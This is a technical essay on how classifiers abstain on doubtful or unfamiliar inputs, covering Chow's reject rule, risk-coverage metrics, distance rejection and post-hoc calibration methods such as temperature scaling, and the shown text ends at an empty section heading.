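# Calibration, Reject Options and Trained Scoring Models as Ways to Make Classifiers Abstain on Unfamiliar Inputs

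## What it means for a classifier to abstain, and how abstention is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or assign a diagnosis to a scan. After training on labelled examples, it names a class for every input it receives, including inputs that look nothing like those examples. A classifier abstains when it names no class, so that a person or a slower procedure can take over. Researchers also call this ability a reject option, selective classification or selective prediction. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes the aim as a model that signals "I don't know" when it cannot predict correctly, and adds that most models in practical use cannot do this.

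Researchers have three main ways to make a classifier abstain. Calibration adjusts the probabilities that a classifier attaches to its answers until they match how often the answers are right. A reject rule withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some cut-off. A trained scoring model is a second model whose score the system uses to reject or weaken the classifier's predictions. Whether any of these works depends on why the classifier is likely to be wrong and on what counts as success, so both need to be specified first.

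### Why a softmax cannot answer "none of these"

A neural network with K classes computes K raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability is called the maximum softmax probability, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) use it as the baseline score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It is the default measure of confidence. Confidence here means any number attached to a prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right.

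Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. Suppose a photograph of a gorilla produces a logit of 4 for "ape" and 1 for "bear". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If a photograph of a house number produces logits of −4 and −7, the classifier also gives it a 0.95 probability of being an ape. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 3 in both cases, so its output doesn't show that both logits for the house number are very low.

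This happens because the division forces the probabilities to sum to one. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out, for a classifier of radio signals, that this makes sense only if the listed classes cover every possible input. With two classes, the top probability can't fall below 0.5, however odd the input. But 0.5 is also the correct output for an ordinary animal that is equally likely to be an ape or a bear, so even the lowest possible confidence doesn't show that the input is neither.

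An obvious fix is to add a class called "other". In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) accept this for uninteresting things the developer already has in mind, but object that nobody can train on examples of every unknown object. For example, training the "other" class on house numbers does not specifically prepare the classifier for meerkats.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

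An ambiguous input is of a familiar kind but could belong to more than one class. For example, a classifier may have been trained on many apes and bears, but a photograph of a dark shape at dusk may not show enough detail to tell which it is. An unfamiliar input is unlike the training data, as a house number would be for this classifier. The literature calls unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution" or "novel".

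The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection roughly as follows. More training data does not resolve ambiguity when the input lacks the detail needed to decide its class. It also does not help when the model is too simple, such as one that draws a straight boundary between two classes that meet along a curve, and the survey counts those mistakes as ambiguity too. Novelty arises because no training set contains every situation, sensors break, conditions drift away from those in the training data, and some people construct inputs to mislead a classifier.

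Ambiguity concerns $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label Y given the input X. Familiarity concerns $P(X)$, how likely such an input is to occur. A standard classifier learns to estimate $P(Y \mid X)$ but not $P(X)$. The central criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is that uncertainty about which known label fits is different from uncertainty about whether the input came from the training distribution. In the paper's example, a classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs, even though it resembles neither animal.

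Unfamiliar inputs come in two sorts, which a good system should handle differently. Under covariate shift, the classes are known but look different. For example, the ape-and-bear classifier might be given a breed of ape that was absent from its training data. The correct answer, "ape", is still on its list, and the classifier may well give it. Other examples are blurred photographs, scans from another hospital's machine and satellite images from another season. Under new-class shift, the input belongs to no class on the list, so every possible answer is wrong. These inputs range from "near" out-of-distribution, such as a meerkat, which is at least an animal in an animal photograph, to "far" out-of-distribution, such as a house number. Distribution shift is the general name for any such difference between training and test data.

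The system should reject the new ape if the purpose is to catch unfamiliar inputs. If the purpose is to catch wrong answers, it should reject the ape only when the classifier has misidentified it. Jaeger and colleagues argue for the second purpose wherever there is a defined classifier whose mistakes somebody wants to prevent, partly because people can disagree about how different a breed must look to count as an outlier. That seems right for most uses. A hospital might reasonably refuse all answers on images from a scanner it has never tested, even correct ones, but it would then be enforcing a rule about where the classifier may operate, and should measure how well that rule is enforced. Under new-class shift, both purposes require rejecting every unfamiliar input, because all the classifier's answers to them are wrong.

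### A predictor, a score and a threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The predictor f names a class, and the selection function g decides whether to release it. In practice g compares a confidence score κ with a threshold θ:

$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{no answer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

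Under this definition, κ can be a score that is not a probability, and it can come from outside the classifier. It can be the maximum softmax probability, a correctness scorer or a familiarity scorer. A correctness scorer is a model or output trained to predict whether the classifier is right. A familiarity scorer estimates whether the input resembles the training data, regardless of the predicted class. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a rejector with no access to the predictor's output mostly suits novelty rejection, because it can easily do little except compare the input with the training data. To detect ambiguity, it would have to reproduce the predictor's behaviour without seeing it.

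A system may also use the score to down-weight a prediction instead of withholding it. Down-weighting moves the class probabilities closer to equal, in proportion to how unfamiliar the input seems, and whoever receives the probabilities decides what to do.

The threshold is a separate choice. An operator can set it on held-out data (labelled examples kept out of training) to meet a practical limit, such as rejecting a fifth of the inputs or letting through at most 5% errors. The limit carries over to new inputs only to the extent that they resemble the held-out data.

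### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Two numbers describe a selective classifier at a given threshold. Coverage is the fraction of inputs it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. For n inputs, with $g(x_i)$ equal to 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

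The symbol $\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]$ is 1 when the answer differs from the true label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise.

The table lists ten example predictions from a classifier with several classes, sorted from most to least confident. Three of them are wrong. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold to accept that prediction and all those above it.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
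|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.75 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.65 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

At full coverage the risk is 30%. A threshold of 0.90 halves the coverage and lowers the risk to 20%. But a stricter threshold can also increase the risk. Going from seven answers to three raises it from 14% to 33%, because a mistake made with 0.95 confidence is now one of only three answers. Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve.

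Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, summarise the curve by its area, the AURC, which they compute as the mean of the selective risks over all thresholds:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the selective risk when the system answers only the i most confident inputs. Averaging the last column gives an AURC of 0.187. Lower is better, but the number means little on its own. A perfect confidence score would rank all three mistakes last, for an AURC of 0.065. A random confidence score has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, which is 0.30 here. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) rescales AURC so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. On that scale the ten predictions score 0.52, about midway between perfect and random ranking.

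AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence ranks predictions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give about 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, seven correct and three wrong predictions form 21 pairs. If the correct prediction has the higher confidence in 15 of them, the AUROC is 71%. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, researchers compute the same quantity with familiar and unfamiliar inputs in place of correct and wrong predictions. "AUROC" in a paper may refer to either measure, and a confidence score can do well on one and badly on the other.

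AUROC can improve when a classifier gets worse. Suppose a change in training makes the classifier's ninth answer, at confidence 0.60, wrong as well. AUROC rises from 71% to 83%, because the new mistake sits near the bottom of the ranking, where it is easy to catch. AURC worsens from 0.187 to 0.208. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because some methods of producing a confidence score also alter the classifier, and a method should not score better for adding mistakes that it can then detect.

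Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives confident mistakes too much weight. The mistake at 0.95 counts in eight of the ten selective risks, and when few answers are released it makes up a large share of them. It contributes 0.143 of the total 0.187. They propose dividing the number of released mistakes by all inputs instead of only the answered ones, which makes a mistake's weight proportional to its place in the ranking. Averaged over the ten rows, this gives 0.12, of which the confident mistake contributes 0.08. An operator who mainly fears confident mistakes may not mind AURC's heavier weighting, and AURC remains the more common measure.

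### Calibration concerns the values, rejection their order

None of the measures so far asks whether a confidence of 0.9 means anything. Calibration does. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p is correct:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

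$\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is defined over a population of inputs, so a classifier that is calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another.

The ten predictions have a mean confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 70%, so the classifier is overconfident on the whole. The usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's size:

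$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose the predictions are split into two bins at 0.75, with 0.75 itself in the lower one. The upper bin holds six predictions with a mean confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 83%, a gap of about 9 points. The lower bin holds four, with a mean confidence of 64% and an accuracy of 50%, a gap of about 14 points. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an ECE of about 11%. With so few predictions, the ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. Ten bins of equal width would give about 22%. The two-bin figure is lower because overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel within wide bins.

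If the ten confidences were instead, in order, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.80, 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, mean confidence would equal accuracy in both of the original bins, and the two-bin ECE would drop from 11% to zero. But the order is the same as before, so a system that answers half its inputs would answer the same five and make the same mistake. The selective risks in the table, AURC and AUROC would not change either, because they depend only on the order of the confidences, while ECE depends on their values. Better calibration from a method such as temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, therefore does not necessarily improve abstention.

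Jaeger and colleagues treat calibration and ranking as independent requirements, and the same ten predictions can be altered to meet either one without the other. If all ten have a confidence of 0.70, calibration is perfect, but no threshold separates right answers from wrong ones. If the original confidences are kept and the three mistakes are moved to the bottom three places, the ranking is perfect and a system that answers only the top seven makes no errors, but the two-bin ECE rises to 20%.

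## 1957–1994: The rule for rejecting doubtful inputs, and the inputs it misses

The standard reject rule comes from work on machines that read cheques and other business documents. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, considered a machine that reads numerals printed in magnetic ink. A read head turns each character into an electrical signal, and the machine must identify the character from that signal. Worn printing and electrical noise distort the signal, so it rarely matches any character exactly. Chow worked out when the machine should name a character and when it should reject the document, for example so that a person can inspect it. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprinted this paper and Chow's 1970 sequel, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*.

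### Deriving the rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs d. For an input x, let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that its true class is k. If the classifier answers k, it is wrong with probability $1 - p_k(x)$, which is therefore the expected cost of that answer. The cheapest answer is the most probable class. Rejection costs d whatever the true class is, so it is the cheaper option when

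$$1 - \max_k p_k(x) > d, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \max_k p_k(x) < 1 - d$$

For each input, Chow's rule chooses whichever has the lower expected loss, classifying or rejecting. No other rule can achieve a lower overall expected loss, because the overall loss is an average over inputs and the decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other.

Real costs reduce to a single number in the same way. If a right answer costs $W_c$, a rejection $W_r$ and an error $W_e$, then $d = (W_r - W_c)/(W_e - W_c)$. For example, if a misread cheque costs a bank £20 to put right and a clerk can type one in for £1, d is 0.05 and the machine should answer only when its most probable reading has a probability of at least 95%. With K classes, the largest probability is never below 1/K, so the rule rejects nothing once d exceeds $1 - 1/K$. With two classes, it never rejects if a rejection costs more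 than half as much as an error.

Chow's 1957 version can also treat some errors as worse than others. Reading a four as an asterisk, for example, may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The machine computes the expected loss for each possible answer and for rejection, and chooses the option with the lowest.

### The trade-off between errors and rejections

Consider two equally likely classes and a single measurement x. In class 1, x has a normal distribution around −1. In class 2 it has a normal distribution around +1. Both have variance 1. The ratio of the two densities at x is

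$$\frac{f_2(x)}{f_1(x)} = \frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}} = e^{2x}, \quad\text{so}\quad p_2(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

The probability of class 2 is the logistic function of 2x. It is 0.5 at x = 0 and reaches 0.8 where $e^{2x} = 4$, at x ≈ 0.69. With d = 0.2, the rule therefore rejects every input between about −0.69 and 0.69. The table gives the results for several values of d.

| Cost of rejection, d | Rejects x between | Share rejected | Wrong answers, as a share of all inputs | Selective risk |
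|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nothing | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | −0.42 and 0.42 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.2 | −0.69 and 0.69 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | −1.10 and 1.10 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | −1.47 and 1.47 | 67.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

Most rejected answers would have been right. Going from d = 0.5 to d = 0.3 rejects about a fifth of the inputs, and two in five of those would have been errors. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 rejects another 15% of the inputs, of which only one in fourteen would have been an error. Chow's 1970 paper gives the general relation. If E is the share of wrong answers and R the share of rejections, then

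$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -d$$

An input right at the threshold has a largest probability of $1-d$, so a classifier that answered such inputs would get a fraction $d$ of them wrong. At $d = 0.2$, tightening the threshold slightly loses four right answers for each error it removes.

Adding up these small steps gives the error rate from the rejection rates alone:

$$E(d) = -\int_0^d s \, dR(s)$$

Chow pointed out that computing this requires no labeled data. The calculation adds up the doubt remaining in the accepted answers. At d = 0.2 in the example, the accepted inputs have an average confidence of 93.2%, which implies the selective risk of 6.8% in the table.

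Calculating the error rate from the rejections works only if the classifier's probabilities are correct. Fukunaga and Kessell tested the calculation in 1972 by simulating two classes described by eight measurements. They estimated the distributions from limited samples, in some runs with only two training examples per measurement. The calculated error rate then fell far below the actual one, because a classifier built on poorly estimated distributions was overconfident and the calculation missed some of its errors.

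### Setting an error limit or a coverage instead of a cost

Operators who can't quantify how bad a rejection is may still have a limit on errors or on the share of inputs they can reject. Chow's 1957 paper proves that, for any fixed rejection rate, rejecting the inputs whose largest class probability falls below a threshold gives the fewest errors.

Later theory treated such limits more generally. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the balance between risk and coverage, mainly for problems without noise, where a classifier can avoid errors entirely by abstaining on enough inputs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compared three goals:

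- minimise the total cost, given a cost of rejection;
- maximise coverage, given a limit on selective risk;
- minimise selective risk, given a minimum coverage.

They proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for all three. The rule is to accept the classifier's answer to an input if its expected loss is below a threshold, and to reject it if the loss is above. When all errors have the same loss, the expected loss is $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$. Only the way of finding the threshold differs. In the two-class example, a 5% limit on selective risk means rejecting inputs between −0.91 and 0.91, as if d were 0.14. A minimum coverage of 80% means rejecting those between −0.41 and 0.41, as if d were 0.30. The result also holds for a classifier that isn't the best possible one, provided the expected loss is calculated for the answers it actually gives.

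When many inputs lie exactly at the threshold, the optimal rule may have to accept some of them at random. One of Chow's 1970 examples has two uniform distributions that partly overlap. Everywhere in the overlap, which contains 37.5% of the inputs, the more likely class has a probability of two thirds. A fixed threshold can only accept the whole overlap, with errors on 12.5% of all inputs, or reject all of it and make no errors. An operator who can check only 10% of the inputs has to pick them at random from the overlap.

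All of this requires knowing the expected loss, or at least being able to rank inputs by it. Franc and colleagues derive their thresholds from the true distribution of inputs and labels, but in practice an operator has to set them from a sample. Work on that problem produced guaranteed thresholds for deep networks.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's proof requires the true class probabilities for the inputs the machine will receive in use. He acknowledged that realistic noise statistics are hard to obtain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that his rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a classifier's probabilities are too high for class 2 but not for class 1, a higher threshold for class 2 can compensate.

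Some mismatches between training and use are easy to repair. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, corrects for a change in how common the classes are by dividing each output by the class's share of the training data, multiplying by its share in use, and rescaling the results to sum to one. In the two-class example, an input at x = 0.9 has an 86% probability of belonging to class 2. If class 2 makes up only a tenth of the inputs in use, the corrected probability is 40%. The uncorrected rule with d = 0.2 would still accept "class 2", although that answer is now more likely to be wrong than right. The correction works only if the inputs within each class look the same as before, so it doesn't cover a class whose appearance has changed or one missing from the training data.

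Early practice often used scores that were not probabilities. One simple scheme in Chow's 1957 paper rejects a character when the second-highest score exceeds a set fraction of the highest. Similarly, Le Cun and colleagues (1990) built a neural network to read handwritten digits from US postcodes and rejected a digit when the gap between the network's two highest outputs was too small. They could reduce the error rate to 1% by rejecting about 9% of the digits. Such a score can rank ambiguous digits well without being a probability. Bishop adds that applying Chow's threshold itself to a network requires outputs that represent the class probabilities.

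Like the maximum softmax probability, however, this gap only compares the known classes with each other. A smudge that looks slightly like a 7 and not at all like any other digit can have a large gap.

### An input far from both classes

Suppose the two-class system receives x = 10. The probability of class 2 is $1/(1+e^{-20})$, which differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, so Chow's rule accepts the answer at any realistic value of d. Yet the density of the data at x = 10 is only about $5 \times 10^{-19}$, compared with 0.23 at x = 1. The input lies nine standard deviations from the centre of the nearer class, and such inputs should almost never occur.

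The density has no influence on the decision because it cancels out. By Bayes' theorem, with $\pi_k$ as the share of class k,

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k f_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j(x)}$$

The denominator is the overall density of the data at x. At x = 10 both of its terms are tiny, but the one for class 2 is about half a billion times larger. The calculation is correct if one of the two classes must have produced the input. But a reading of 10 more plausibly came from a broken sensor or a third class, and the model assigns zero probability to both of those possibilities.

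Chow's proof excludes such inputs from the start. In both papers, he deletes any region where the density is zero and assumes it is above zero everywhere else. This doesn't affect his result, because inputs that never occur can't add to the cost. But the guarantee doesn't cover such inputs if they turn up later, and changing the target from a cost to an error limit or a coverage doesn't help. All three versions of the rule accept x = 10, because the expected loss there is lower than anywhere between the two classes.

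### Distance rejection

An obvious remedy is to check the density directly. Dubuisson and Masson (1993), in *A Statistical Decision Rule with Incomplete Knowledge about Classes*, combined Chow's test with what they called distance rejection. As Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, set it out, the system rejects an input when the overall density falls below a threshold $C_D$:

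$$f(x) = \sum_k \pi_k f_k(x) < C_D$$

In the two-class example, setting $C_D = 0.001$ rejects every input below −4.25 or above 4.25. Combined with Chow's rule at d = 0.2, this means the system classifies only inputs between 0.69 and 4.25 on either side of zero. The extra test rejects x = 10 while rejecting only about 6 in 10,000 inputs from the two known classes.

Boatas and colleagues applied both tests to catalytic converters, which lose efficiency with age. They had measurements from a fresh converter and from one so worn that the car reached the legal emissions limit, but none from the stages in between, because ageing a converter on a test bench is slow and expensive. A standard classifier would have labelled each intermediate converter either "good" or "bad". Distance rejection could label it unknown, but it could also give that label to a converter in worse condition than the worn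 one, and the car's monitoring system needs to distinguish the two. The researchers therefore defined separate rejection areas on either side of the "bad" class. They had not yet measured how often the system would raise false alarms.

Their paper also gives a useful interpretation of the density threshold. Suppose unfamiliar inputs form a class of their own, spread evenly over a region of volume V. Rejecting below $C_D$ is then the same as choosing the most probable class, if the unfamiliar class has the share

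$$P(\text{unfamiliar}) = \frac{C_D}{1/V + C_D}$$

If unfamiliar readings are spread evenly between −50 and 50, using a threshold of 0.001 means assuming that about 9% of all inputs are unfamiliar. If an operator expects only one in a million, the threshold falls to $10^{-8}$ and the outer limits move from 4.25 to 6.8. The right threshold therefore depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which can't be estimated from the training data. Boatas and colleagues also concede that the assumption of an even spread is wrong.

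### Bishop's density model

Distance rejection is straightforward when the classifier has a density for each class. A neural network has no such densities because it learns the class probabilities directly. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop proposed fitting a separate model of the input density to the same training data and distrusting the network wherever that density is low. He was concerned that industrial users could not show that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use, and he tested the method on a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines.

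Training explains why low density should matter. A network learns by reducing its average error over the training examples. With many examples, this average approaches

$$\int \text{error}(x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

where p(x) is the density of the training inputs. In regions where p(x) is close to zero, the network can produce almost any output without a noticeable effect on the total. Its output at x = 10 then depends on how its fitted curve happens to continue beyond the data.

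Bishop estimated the density with Parzen windows, a method that places a small bell-shaped bump on each of the n training inputs $x_i$ and averages them:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(x;\, x_i, \sigma^2 I)$$

The width σ controls how far each training example's influence reaches. The score $\hat{p}(x)$ does not depend on the network's prediction, so Bishop's density model is an early familiarity scorer.

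In *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, Smyth similarly proposed pairing a density model with a classifier to monitor equipment when the training data did not cover every possible fault. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) also built a density model, but only of "normal" states, and used it to find epileptic seizures in medical recordings.

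Bishop's proposal assumes that the network is unreliable where the density is low and reliable where it is high, but either assumption can fail. In the two-class example, an input at x = 4.5 falls below the density threshold of 0.001, but if it comes from one of the two known classes, "class 2" is right more than 99.9% of the time. The threshold would also miss a third class centred on +1, because its typical inputs have the same density as those of class 2. The classifier would label them "class 2" with about 88% confidence.

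Even when unfamiliar inputs do lead to more errors, rejecting all of them may not be worthwhile. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a sleep-stage classifier, trained only on adults, that was 77.7% accurate on adults and 66.8% accurate on children. An outlier detector rejected most of the children's data. But the classifier is right about twice as often as it is wrong on children, so under Chow's rule rejecting all of their data is worthwhile only if a rejection is less than a third as bad as an error. Deciding whether to reject the unfamiliar group therefore requires an estimate of the error rate on it, and so some labelled examples from it, as well as a measure of familiarity.

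The density estimate is also least certain far from the training data, where it matters most. If the training input nearest to x = 10 is at x = 4, its bump has fallen to about 1% of its peak height by x = 10 when σ is 2, but to about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ of it when σ is 0.5. The data barely constrain the estimate at that distance, so it depends largely on the choice of width. The problem gets worse as the number of measurements per input grows. Dividing the range of one measurement into ten intervals gives ten cells to fill with training examples, and doing the same for ten measurements gives ten billion. An image has thousands of pixels, and density models that could handle inputs of that size arrived only with deep learning.

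## 1999–2017: Making predicted probabilities match accuracy

Chow's rule compares the largest class probability with 1 − d, so a classifier needs accurate class probabilities to use it. Many classifiers of the 1990s produced scores instead of probabilities, or probabilities that were far off. From 1999, researchers developed post-hoc corrections, which adjust a classifier's outputs after training without changing its weights.

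### What a threshold needs from a probability

Chow's proof uses the true class probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Calibration is a weaker requirement, but it is enough to make his threshold usable. Of the answers a calibrated classifier gives with confidence p, a fraction 1 − p are wrong, so applying Chow's rule to p is the best policy based on confidence alone.

Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the same argument with an umbrella example in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Suppose getting wet is a loss of 0.9 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1. Someone with a calibrated forecast should take an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 10%, even if a better forecaster would have given a different probability for that day.

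If d is the same for every input, a score that only ranks the inputs correctly is also enough, because an operator can find the best cut-off by trial on labelled data. When costs vary from one input to the next, the best cut-off varies too, so the operator needs accurate probabilities as well as a ranking. *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) considers a charity that pays $0.68 to ask a past donor for money. The charity should write to someone likely to give $20 if the probability of a donation is above 3.4%, but to someone likely to give $5 only if it is above 13.6%.

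### Platt scaling

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and computes a signed score f for each input. The sign gives the class. A larger score means that the input lies further from the boundary, but the score is not a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, converted it into one with an S-shaped curve:

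$$P(y = 1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Af + B}}$$

The method fits two numbers. A sets how steep the curve is, and B moves it sideways. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A confident mistake is therefore very expensive. Summed over the examples, with $p_i$ as the fitted probability of class 1, the loss is

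$$-\sum_i \bigl[t_i \log p_i + (1 - t_i)\log(1 - p_i)\bigr]$$

The targets $t_i$ would normally be 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. Platt instead used $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ and $1/(N_- + 2)$, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With eight positive examples, the upper target is 0.9. The change matters when the scores separate the two classes perfectly, because targets of 1 and 0 would make the best-fitting curve infinitely steep and every probability 0 or 1.

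On three datasets, Platt's probabilities were about as good as those from a similar classifier trained directly on the likelihood. In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng later proved that the fitting problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They also found a bug in Platt's published pseudocode, which used the last example's target for every example when calculating the loss.

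In *Moderating the Outputs of Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, Kwok (1999) used a Bayesian method to derive approximate class probabilities for support vector machines, and argued that these made it possible to set meaningful thresholds for rejecting inputs.

### Bins and steps

Platt scaling works well only if the distortion roughly matches the sigmoid curve it fits. Zadrozny and Elkan introduced histogram binning, which doesn't require the distortion to have a particular shape. They sorted the training examples by score, divided them into ten bins of equal size, and used the fraction of positive examples in each bin as the probability for new inputs that fell into it. This fraction is the only number the method fits for each bin, and it minimises the squared error there.

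They designed binning for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the attributes of an input as independent within each class. If a donor's income and address both indicate wealth, such a classifier counts much the same evidence twice. Its probabilities are then too close to 0 or 1, although it often ranks people well. Binning corrects the probabilities but gives everyone in the same bin the same one. Using more bins would give finer distinctions but leave fewer examples for estimating each bin's probability.

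The charity's data also show that an accurate classifier can fail to give useful probabilities. Only about 5% of the 95,412 people in the training set had donated. A standard decision tree, pruned to maximise accuracy, simply predicted "no donation" for everyone, which made it 95% accurate but useless for deciding whom to ask. An unpruned tree divided people into groups that could be too small to give reliable estimates. If all three people in a group had donated, the tree gave the next person in that group a 100% chance of donating. Zadrozny and Elkan pulled such estimates towards the overall rate by adding 200 imaginary people to each group, 5% of them donors, which would reduce that 100% to 6.4%.

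Isotonic regression, which the same two researchers applied to calibration in 2002, fits the bins as well as their values to the data. It fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, again by minimising squared error. Suppose five examples, in order of score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The label falls from 1 to 0 between the second and third examples, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.5. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Because the number of steps depends on the data, the method can fit almost any rising curve, but with few examples it can also fit noise.

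### Temperature scaling

With more than two classes, a binning method needs a separate correction for each class. These corrections can change which class has the highest probability, and the corrected probabilities may not sum to one, so the method rescales them. The other approach extends Platt scaling by adjusting all the logits before the softmax. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of doing this and introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method.

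| Method | Function fitted | Loss | Numbers fitted | With 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | S-shaped curve | negative log-likelihood | 2 | two classes only |
| Histogram binning | one constant per bin | squared error | M bins per class | 1,000 with ten bins |
| Isotonic regression | rising steps | squared error | depends on the data | depends on the data |
| Matrix scaling | softmax of Wz + b | negative log-likelihood | K² + K | 10,100 |
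| Vector scaling | the same, with W diagonal | negative log-likelihood | 2K | 200 |
| Temperature scaling | softmax of z / T | negative log-likelihood | 1 | 1 |

Here z is the list of logits, W is a K-by-K matrix and b is a list of K constants. Matrix scaling lets every logit influence every class. Vector scaling stretches and shifts each logit separately. Temperature scaling divides them all by the same positive number, as follows:

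1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Compute the logits for a set of held-out labelled examples.
3. Find the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the held-out labels:

$$T = \arg\min_{T > 0} \; -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

4. For every new input, divide the logits by this T before applying the softmax.

Suppose a network produces the logits 5, 2 and 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At T = 2 the logits become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. As T grows, each probability approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. A T below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme.

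To see how the data determine T, suppose ten held-out inputs all have these logits, and that seven belong to the first class, two to the second and one to the third. The network's 94% confidence is then much too high. The average loss is 1.07 at T = 1 and is lowest, at 0.80, when T is about 2.2. The predicted probabilities are then 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11, which are close to the observed shares, though adjusting T alone can't match all three exactly. Guo and colleagues show that at the best T, the average logit of the true class (4.0 in this example) equals the average of all the logits weighted by their predicted probabilities.

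### Why networks had become overconfident

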